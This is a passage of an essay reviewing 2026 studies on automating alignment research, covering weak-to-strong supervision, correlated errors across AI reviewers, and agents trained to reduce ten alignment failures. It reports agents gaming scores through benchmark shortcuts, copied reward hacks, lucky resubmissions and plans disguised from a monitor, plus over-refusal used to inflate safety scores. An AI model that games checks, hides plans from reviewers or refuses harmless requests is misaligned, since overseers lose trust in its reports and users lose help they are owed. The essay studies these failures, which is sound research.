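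A common safeguard also failed to catch some of the cheating. Each task had a second test set that was harder or came from another source, and a method that merely exploits quirks of its training data should do badly on such a test. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited the shortcuts passed, probably because the harder problems had the same quirks. If the most common answer is usually right on ordinary competition problems, it may well be usually right on difficult ones. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test agents' ideas on completely new datasets.

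Growing complexity would have been another warning sign, since a method that stacks twenty tricks has probably been fitted to one dataset. The agents' methods became more complicated at first, but their complexity then levelled off while the scores kept rising. This is mildly reassuring about the chat results. Checking for complexity would not have exposed the mathematics shortcut, because that method is very simple.

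### Whether evaluation becomes the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They say people should look for measures on which agents can keep raising their scores for a long time without learning to exploit the measures.

The researchers' own experience supports this. An agent-hour cost $22 and the agents needed little direction, but the tasks left openings for cheating even though the researchers had prepared them carefully. The researchers also report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have. This is some evidence for Leike's old claim that evaluation is easier than generation, but the case was favourable because the solutions came with a score, which a proposal for aligning a superintelligence would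 not. The researchers already knew from the score which methods worked, so they only had to work out how those methods worked and look for cheating.

Anthropic adds that agents may not need "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, if they can run enough cheap experiments. A month earlier, in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) had also described carrying out research as increasingly cheap, but thought this made good taste more valuable. Africa saw the hard parts as deciding which directions matter and turning a vague worry into a precise question. AI could suggest precise versions of the worry, but a person had to judge whether any captured it, and Africa did not expect this to change within 18 months.

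The experiment fits both positions, because they concern different kinds of taste. Within a problem that already had a score, the agents could replace much of a researcher's judgement with many attempts. But Burns and colleagues had already set the problem when they decided to let a weak model stand in for the human supervisor, and PGR follows from that choice. The agents never had to ask whether a half-billion-parameter model makes the kinds of mistakes people make, and they could not have found out by submitting more attempts to the scoring service.

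People did more in this research than propose directions. They also chose the problem, built the tasks, discarded results obtained by cheating, and thought of trying the methods on other data. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that once machines can propose good research directions, they will have taken over the only meaningful role people played. That view understates the other work people did, as does the phrase "designing evaluations". Even if machines could propose good directions, a good deal of alignment research would remain with humans.

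### From scored problems to unscored ones

The researchers also hope to use bootstrapping on problems that have no automatic score, which they write would be possible if weak-to-strong supervision were solved "in a general way". Anthropic's example is planning research projects. People can judge such plans, but not very well, so their judgements would serve as the weak labels. A good enough method would use these labels to draw out Claude's better judgement, and Claude could then evaluate work that people find hard to assess.

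If this worked, it would largely answer the critics who say that people cannot recognise good alignment research. Agents can work on this problem because it has a score, and a solution would be a tool for problems that have none. That is a good reason to have chosen it over an easier problem.

It is hard to tell whether this has worked, because calculating a PGR requires correct answers and research plans have none. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that people cannot directly measure how well training carries over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on that task. The agents' second method shows how much this could matter. It improved results on chat and mathematics but worsened them on code, and the researchers found out only because they had an answer key for code. If the third task had involved research plans instead, they would have seen the two successes and had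 no answer key to reveal the failure.

If a method worked on forty out of forty scored subjects, from chemistry to contract law, it would be reasonable to expect it to work on a forty-first. But the best method so far had been tried on only three subjects, with one pair of models, and its PGR fell by half on one of them. Whatever makes research plans hard to score may also make them different from all the scored subjects.

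A further problem is that methods like EM posterior, which use the strong model's estimates to correct the teacher's, depend on the two making different mistakes. Suppose a human reviewer wrongly prefers plan B, and the strong model, which was trained on human writing, also gives B a 70% chance of being better. With the same reliable-witness figures as before, the method raises that chance to about 91% because it treats the shared mistake as confirmation.

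These methods also assume that the strong model is acting in good faith, which is reasonable for a four-billion-parameter model that nobody suspects of scheming. The method that scored 0.93 rewards confident answers that stay the same when the options are swapped. A model that wanted people to adopt a bad plan could confidently recommend it in either order.

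## The argument that honest AI researchers could still mislead

Automated research could mislead people even if the AIs doing it are honest. Bowkis and colleagues made this case in detail in May 2026. They focus on research that looks sound, contains errors nobody notices, and persuades a company to deploy a misaligned system. They leave aside sabotage by a scheming agent and the possibility that nobody finds a method that works.

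### The overall safety assessment

In each round of Bowkis and colleagues' plan, Agent N and human researchers produce an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Calibrated means that about 95% of the systems given a 95% chance of being safe are safe. The assessment could be a structured argument, a risk report or one expert's judgement.

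Agent N+1 will help assess Agent N+2, so the assessment of Agent N+1 also has to cover whether people will be able to judge its research. Even an agent with no hidden aims could write faulty papers so persuasive that nobody could make a calibrated estimate for Agent N+2.

At first, people choose the research goals and decide what the results mean, while agents build tests and run experiments. Later, agents also propose the research directions, invent the measures of success and draft the assessments. People then act roughly like a funding body reviewing the research it funded. If an agent invents a flawed measure at that stage, all the research that tries to improve scores on it inherits the flaw.

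### Crisp tasks and fuzzy ones

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether somebody has done it. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can say exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people are so good at it that they can easily supervise a machine doing it. Deciding what a research paper implies is also fuzzy, and people are much less reliable at it.

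Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A company could correct for random mistakes by asking more reviewers and taking the majority view, but this doesn't help when most reviewers make the same mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, despite the lack of evidence for it, so a vote among them would have endorsed the idea.

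Every safety assessment involves at least two of these tasks. Researchers can't safely give a very capable system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much the substitutes reveal about the real system, and combine many such results into one probability. Even work that looks crisp involves fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

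Physicists eventually gave up the aether because experiments went against it, but alignment researchers may not get such a correction in time. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares alignment researchers with a company that trains an AI to make money. The company can start with a virtual trading account and then use a real one, learning more at each step and risking only money. The equivalent final step in alignment is to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

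### Why the errors might be harder to spot

Alignment research done by humans also involves fuzzy tasks, so it contains errors that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in research done by AIs to be harder to find.

One reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval. Training removes the mistakes that raters catch and leaves those they miss. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but nobody adjusts their brains after every review. There is some direct evidence for this. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wen and others that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing without making answers more correct.

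Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can often tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent's writing style could reveal to a model that it is being tested, and few reviewers would check for that. They also imagine an agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could also reveal the test, but this example is weaker because anyone who sees the file name will notice the problem.

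Other AI systems might catch what people miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI reviewers check them. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. But Litvak did not count false alarms, and the planted errors were not ones that training had selected for escaping notice. In all seven errors that no reviewer found, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. That fits Wentworth's worry that people can check an idea an AI offers but not whether it has left something out.

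The volume of AI research is another problem, because reviewers in a hurry miss more errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents broad topics in optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had results that would take them at least several months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, which is encouraging about the agents but is little evidence about errors that their checks would miss.

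Reviewers also need more than the finished paper to review research well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes audits for hidden flaws in AI-written research. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while those who also had records of how the AI did the work were right 81.5% of the time. A company can easily keep such records, but reading them adds to reviewers' work.

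A solution for superintelligence might also rest on an argument that people cannot follow, perhaps because it uses unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that a machine learned from vast amounts of data. This is the most speculative of the five reasons. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods their agents found in April.

The remaining reason is that AI systems tend to be wrong about the same things. This can do the most damage to a safety assessment, because it can make the conclusion wrong even when no single paper contains a mistake.

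### Ten studies and one assumption

Suppose that Agent N has written ten studies, and each concludes that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Each study has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. There is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case every study misleads. If the theory is true, each study still has its own 20% chance of misleading. The probability that all of n studies mislead is then

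0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Number of studies | All mislead, if independent | All mislead, if they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Suppose that a system that is not scheming always gets a clean result, and that people initially thought scheming was as likely as not. Clean results from ten studies that share a theory should then lower the probability of scheming to about 9%. Somebody who overlooks the shared theory would put it at one in ten million, underestimating the risk by a factor of about a million.

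After the third study, further studies of the same kind are nearly useless. The company would do much better to test the theory. If it could reduce the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the chance that all ten studies mislead would also fall to about 1%.

This is easy to correct once someone notices the shared theory, but some connections are hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies can depend on one another as a group even when every pair looks independent. Suppose studies A and B each mislead half the time, independently, and C misleads whenever A and B are both right or both wrong. Knowing whether one study misleads doesn't help predict whether any other single study does. Yet all three mislead together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent studies would.

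Connections can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it could not may fail at once. A reader who replied to Bowkis and colleagues online compared this to the models banks used to price mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts had estimated how the risks were related using data from a period when house prices only rose, so the models looked sound until prices fell.

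### How many opinions nine machines are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI systems share their mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

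effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

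Models from different companies shared nearly as many errors as models from the same company, so using several companies' models did not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. If that continues, the problem will get worse as the agents improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

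Panels of people did better in Kohli's analysis, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This supports the claim that AI research is more correlated than human research, but the comparison favours people because the majority of them defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct. The comparison therefore misses the mistakes that matter most here, the widely shared kind that kept the aether in physics.

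Litvak's result looks more hopeful than Kohli's partly because the tasks differ. Kohli's judges voted, so a model that was right could be outvoted by others that shared a mistake. When reviewers search for errors, only one of them needs to find each error. A company would therefore probably gain more by asking several models what is wrong with a safety assessment than by asking them to vote on it.

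### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also become alike by reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents wrote programs to solve problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by cheating.

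Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If nine teammates each had a 94% chance of cheating, all nine would cheat in about 57% of teams. Anyone who treated the nine results as independent confirmations would be badly misled.

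In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected cheats were labeled unacceptable, but agents could still see from the code how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, the share of cheats was 30% where honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of warned agents still cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

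None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu and colleagues also found that cheating spreads between agents, but in their tests an earlier Claude model copied it far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid's experiments show that agents with no hidden long-term plan can all go wrong together because of one accepted piece of bad work. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors mainly to the agents' common training, the biases of human reviewers, and shared methods and assumptions. A shared record of accepted work can also cause them, and automated research teams often have one, as the nine agents in the April experiment did. Vaid's experiments do not test whether subtle errors escape human review, because the agents broke an explicit rule in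 a way that a reader of the code could see.

### Two incomplete remedies

Since people cannot reliably reward good work on hard-to-supervise tasks, Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train agents to do it.

The first is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers might want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They cannot easily score such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score its predictions. The agent may learn a lot about what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, it will have learned to predict the wrong thing. Developers would need either a theory of when skills carry over or some way to judge the experiments directly.

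The second remedy, scalable oversight, is meant to supply that judgement. Methods such as debate and amplification divide a hard question into parts that people can answer. In a safety assessment, though, some parts are still fuzzy. For example, experts could easily disagree about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about Agent N+1. Dividing the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

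Combining the answers is even harder. Debate works best on a deductive argument, because a single faulty step defeats it and the judge can focus on that step. A safety assessment relies on many pieces of evidence, some of which are correlated. A judge could correctly find that each of the ten studies has a 20% chance of being misleading, but then multiply those chances as if the studies were independent and conclude that the overall risk is one in ten million.

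Engineers sometimes map which claims depend on which to calculate the overall risk, but this accounts only for connections somebody has thought of. A company could also have an agent pick the few most important studies, but then it must trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest another approach, in which one agent condenses a large body of research into a few new studies and a second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read. But scoring those predictions rewards a faithful summary whether or not the conclusions are true, so a false theory behind all the original studies could go unnoticed.

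They also propose testing such methods on questions with known answers, such as those experts can judge but beginners cannot. In another test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help. This would at least show which kinds of review miss which kinds of error.

### Whether people would be fooled

One reader replied that people would know some AI research was bad without knowing which parts, so they would give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main harm would be lost productivity, and people would stay close to their existing beliefs instead of becoming falsely confident.

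Careful researchers would probably do that, but general distrust does not correct for a mistake the studies share. Suppose the company distrusts Agent N enough to raise its estimate of the chance that each of the ten studies misleads from 20% to 50%. If it still treats the studies as independent, it will put the chance that all ten mislead at about 0.1%, when the shared theory alone makes it at least 10%. The company has to limit its confidence in the ten studies taken together, which requires some idea of what they have in common.

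Another reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, thought the part of the problem that can't be supervised is smaller than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field measure how many of the relevant situations their tests cover, and they have methods for finding situations they missed. This makes part of a vague question measurable. The reader conceded that these methods don't address correlated evidence and can't establish whether a test is relevant to alignment.

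A third reader objected that the paper describes AI systems that test their successors, whereas many people hope AI systems will work out a complete theory of alignment. A program could check the proofs in such a theory, but judging whether its assumptions hold for a real network is another fuzzy task, and ten studies that relied on the theory would all share its faults.

Nobody has compared how many undetected errors AI and human alignment research contain, so we don't know whether automation makes the problem worse overall. Human alignment researchers are few, and many of them have read the same essays, so their mistakes are probably correlated too. Carlsmith is more optimistic about experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Still, there is good enough evidence that models share mistakes and can produce more than people can review that a company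 should not count a thousand AI studies as a thousand separate reasons for confidence.

For now, researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by choosing problems where people do not have to judge each result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites Bowkis and colleagues' warning as a reason to judge fixes by benchmarks chosen in advance.

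## The August 2026 experiment on ten alignment failures

That paper describes an experiment that Chen and colleagues first published on 28 August 2026, under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set Claude agents to work on ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). In April, the agents had looked for a way to supervise a stronger model. This time they had the more ordinary job of training one small model at a time to misbehave less.

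### Five agents and a leaderboard

For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked an open model with two to seven billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve. Four helper agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, with enough detail to reproduce them. Then five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

In each round, an agent read the survey and the team's results so far, chose a method and wrote the code for it. The code trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The score and the code went onto a forum and leaderboard, where the other agents could build on them. The agent then started the next round with only a file of notes on what it had already tried.

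The rules forbade agents from training the small model on answers written by Claude or any larger model, so they could not simply have it imitate a better-behaved model. About three-quarters of the 1,601 methods used the small model's own answers instead.

### How the score works

Each fault had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training had closed:

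closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model resists 60% of jailbreaks before training and 90% afterwards, it has closed (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75 of the gap to a perfect score. PGR is calculated the same way, but it uses the score of a fully supervised model instead of a perfect score. That model may be far from perfect, so the April and August percentages are not comparable.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gap on three benchmarks, it scores

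(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43,

which is lower than the ordinary average of 0.5. An agent gains most by working on its weakest benchmark. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 would lift the score to 0.49, while raising the 0.8 to 0.9 would lift it only to 0.45. If the model does no better than before on even one benchmark, the whole score is zero.

Using several benchmarks discourages tricks that work on only one. To see how much that mattered, the researchers gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 69% on a second benchmark but only 2% on a third, and it widened the gap by 12% on a fourth. In a larger trial with jailbreaks, the winning methods from three single-benchmark teams made almost no difference, on average, on the benchmarks they had not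 trained for.

With several benchmarks, the agents made progress on all ten faults, though by very different amounts.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
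| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in its material | 79% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |

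### Checks on the agents' work

A model can look safe because it has become useless, so the researchers tested every trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following detailed instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

With only 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose around 11 points and still pass. Under the winning methods, the instruction-following score fell for all ten faults, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance. But if training had no effect on this skill, a fall would be about as likely as a rise, and all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The true chance is somewhat higher because some faults shared a model and therefore a baseline. The agents' methods therefore probably made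 the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic's summary said that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, which this check cannot establish. The later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, makes the more careful claim that capabilities were "largely" preserved.

Before any training, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agent's code. It approved the method only if the training data contained nothing from the benchmarks and nothing written by Claude or a larger model. The agent also had to write a short paper explaining why the fault arises, how the method should fix it and what data the method uses. A second monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the paper didn't match the code or left out something important.

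The agent could not change this paper after seeing the result, so it could not make up a reason for a lucky success. Scientists preregister experiments for the same purpose. The papers also let people examine the methods by reading about them, since nobody could rerun all 1,601 by hand.

One weakness is that the monitor and the agents were the same model, so they probably shared blind spots.

The scoring itself was harder to exploit than in April, because the agents handed over a trained model and never saw the test questions.

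### Training a model to keep to its answer

The winning method against deception is called "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". It worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that could answer a question correctly and then contradict itself under pressure. When asked neutrally, the model would say that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If the user offered a $200 tip for the answer they wanted, or claimed that the capital is Sydney, the model might go along with the falsehood.

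The method first collects the model's answers to neutral questions. It then adds pressure to those questions and trains the model to give the same answers as before. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the aim is only for the model to report what it already believes.

A model trained this way could learn to ignore or contradict anything a user adds. To prevent this, the agent wrote pairs of examples that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and carry on normally after the true one, so it could get both right only by paying attention to whether the statement was true. Other examples taught the model to keep obeying harmless requests, such as requests for a particular format. The whole training set had roughly 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

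The best human proposal for this fault used the same central idea, training the model to match its own honest answers, and also included cases where the pressure favoured the correct answer. It differed mainly in concentrating on questions where the model had given in to the pressure. The agents therefore found a version of a known principle, rather than a new one, that worked very well on these benchmarks.

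The method also deals with only one kind of dishonesty. Chen and colleagues point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different faults, and that fixing one may not fix the other. A scheming model would be another problem, since training it to repeat its neutral answers would not help if those answers were already false.

### Tests the agents did not train for

For each fault, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. It had to test the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, had the model use tools as an agent, which the other benchmarks did not. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults.

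For each fault, the researchers then chose the leading method with the best hidden-benchmark score and tried it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement carried over each time, even when the larger model came from a different developer. But the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters.

They also tested the chosen methods with Petri, an open-source tool that automates the kind of audit Leike had called the best measure of alignment so far. One AI system, the auditor, receives a short description of a fault, invents a situation that might provoke it, and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge, also an AI system, reads the conversation and scores the worst behaviour in it from 1 (safe) to 10. The methods were chosen without Petri, so it is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmarks. The trained models did better than the untrained ones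 on almost every fault and at almost every length of conversation.

The improvement varied a lot. On prompt injection, the average score in three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1, most of the way to 1. On deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. The winning method had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks, but by the same calculation it closed only about 28% in the audit. Petri is a harsher test because one bad moment decides the score, but a reader who saw only the 82% would still think the model much more honest than the audit suggests.

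Beyond some point, a higher leaderboard rank also stopped bringing better audit results. Methods from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner. The researchers offer several possible explanations, including that such small models cannot become much safer. Their test covered only two faults.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge in these conversations, and another Claude model had designed the training, so shared blind spots are a risk here too.

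### When safer means less helpful

A longer trial used much bigger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each for a week, and a Petri audit scored ten kinds of harm together so an agent could not fix one by making another worse. All ten scores improved on both models, with the average falling from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger.

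The agents could have scored much higher by making the models refuse more requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored 21.6%. The researchers rejected another that scored 48% because it made the model refuse harmless requests, which was the reason for 69 of the 73 rejections on that model. They had foreseen the problem and set a limit in advance. Without it, the leaderboard would have rewarded a model that was safer mainly because it was less willing to help.

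### Thirty ideas against 150 attempts

Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, and the main run tried more than 150 methods. The 20% is the average result of six human ideas, both good and bad.

Comparing one group's best score with another's average can make the first group look better when the two are equally good. Suppose every attempt, by a person or an agent, is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 40%. The average score would be 20%, but the best of 150 attempts would typically score almost 40%, so comparing the agents' best score with the people's average would make the agents seem twice as good.

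Comparing the agents' best method with the best human idea is fairer. The agents' winning method in the main run closed 82% of the gap, and the best human idea that passed the capability check closed 51%. Another human idea closed 68% but failed the check. Anthropic's statement that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal seems to refer to the idea that failed, since 82 is about 1.2 times 68.

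The 28 human researchers also had to work without seeing any results. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and spent up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues then wrote the code and trained the models. A researcher whose idea failed on one benchmark could not find out why and try again, even though a single such failure gave the idea a score of zero.

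The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. On two of them, reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero, so the agents only had to score above zero.

The experiment is weak evidence that the agents had better ideas than the researchers, but much stronger evidence that many cheap attempts with feedback beat one careful guess. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips. One human idea, at eight hours of work, cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest either. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should find promising methods and people should then refine them.

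Neither study compared the agents with people who could both invent methods and run experiments. In the April study, the human researchers could run experiments but only tuned published methods. In the August study, they could invent methods but had no way to test them experimentally.

### Whether people need to choose the direction

The researchers also gave each human idea to a new team of agents as a starting point. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully before they could change or abandon it. These 30 runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

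Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either. On jailbreaks, such teams started with more varied methods, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 attempts. In April, by contrast, a team with vague hints beat one without, though that may have been luck. The August agents may also have had enough starting points already from the literature survey.

These results don't show that the agents could do without human ideas, because every team read the same survey of human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods relied on one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a separate trial on sycophancy without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without one closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the trial suggests that the agents benefited from human ideas and could do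 without a person to choose among them.

Two further runs, in which a judge approved only methods that it rated as surprising, had mixed results. For power seeking, the resulting method scored the same on the benchmarks as the ordinary winner but was much safer in Petri's audits. For sycophancy, it did better than the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but worse in the audits.

### Thirty-nine cases of cheating

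After each run, Claude models read through the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and looked for cheating. They found it in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. (Some cases fall into more than one group.)

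None of the 39 became a winning method. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% is the share that the monitors caught, so the true figure could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write down its intention to cheat. The disguised plans are a reason for some doubt. The agents behind them were trying to get past a reviewer, and were found out because they had reasoned about it openly. Anthropic warns that future models may not reason so openly.

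### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In April, one of the agents' methods had failed to improve Claude Sonnet 4. The August study includes a more successful trial on one of Anthropic's own models. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was the weaker model, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability, so the trial resembles the plan in which each system helps to align a more capable successor, although the difference in capability was very small.

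Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It worked on all ten alignment failures at once, and Petri scored its attempts. The researchers rejected any attempt that made the model being trained refuse more harmless requests or become more suspicious of being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

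This is a better result than April's, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5. It had spent 60 hours raising its score on this audit, while Anthropic's usual training has to prepare a model for many more situations. Training for one test may come close to broader training on that test without doing as well on others. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers the ten faults and not alignment overall. Anthropic said the winning solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training, but that figure also compares a narrow job with a much broader one.

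Nor did Sonnet 5 have to judge whether Opus 4.8 was safe to deploy. It only had to produce data that raised a score.

### What people had decided beforehand

Chen and colleagues chose faults for which, as they first put it, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. They did this partly because of the warning from Bowkis and colleagues. The later version refers more accurately to benchmarks specified in advance. People chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, and read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark to check whether it measured the right thing. AI judges then graded many of the answers.

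The experiment still relied on human judgement, but people exercised it before the agents started work, so no agent could talk them into a bad benchmark. However, the agents then had 48 hours to find any flaws in the benchmark. This fits the conclusion of Anthropic's April report that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck.

Some faults have no benchmark because they are too rare or too new. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for several days, so agents could not test hundreds of fixes for them in a weekend. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. They did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers often use to make a model more capable. The ten failures did not include scheming, which matters most when people decide whether to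 trust a successor.

The code and benchmarks are public, but no independent team seems to have published a replication by early December 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from March, is the closest thing to a second result. It described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. This makes it less likely that the August result was a fluke, but both came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme.

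In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects agents to become good at finding training methods that raise a benchmark score, but counts choosing what to measure as separate, harder work. People might also become better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. In that case, training a model to maximize its score on the best available measures could leave it less aligned than following their best guess about how to train it. Cotton-Barratt does not discuss the August experiment, and nothing in it went that badly wrong, but on deception the agents kept raising the benchmark score well after the audits stopped showing improvement.
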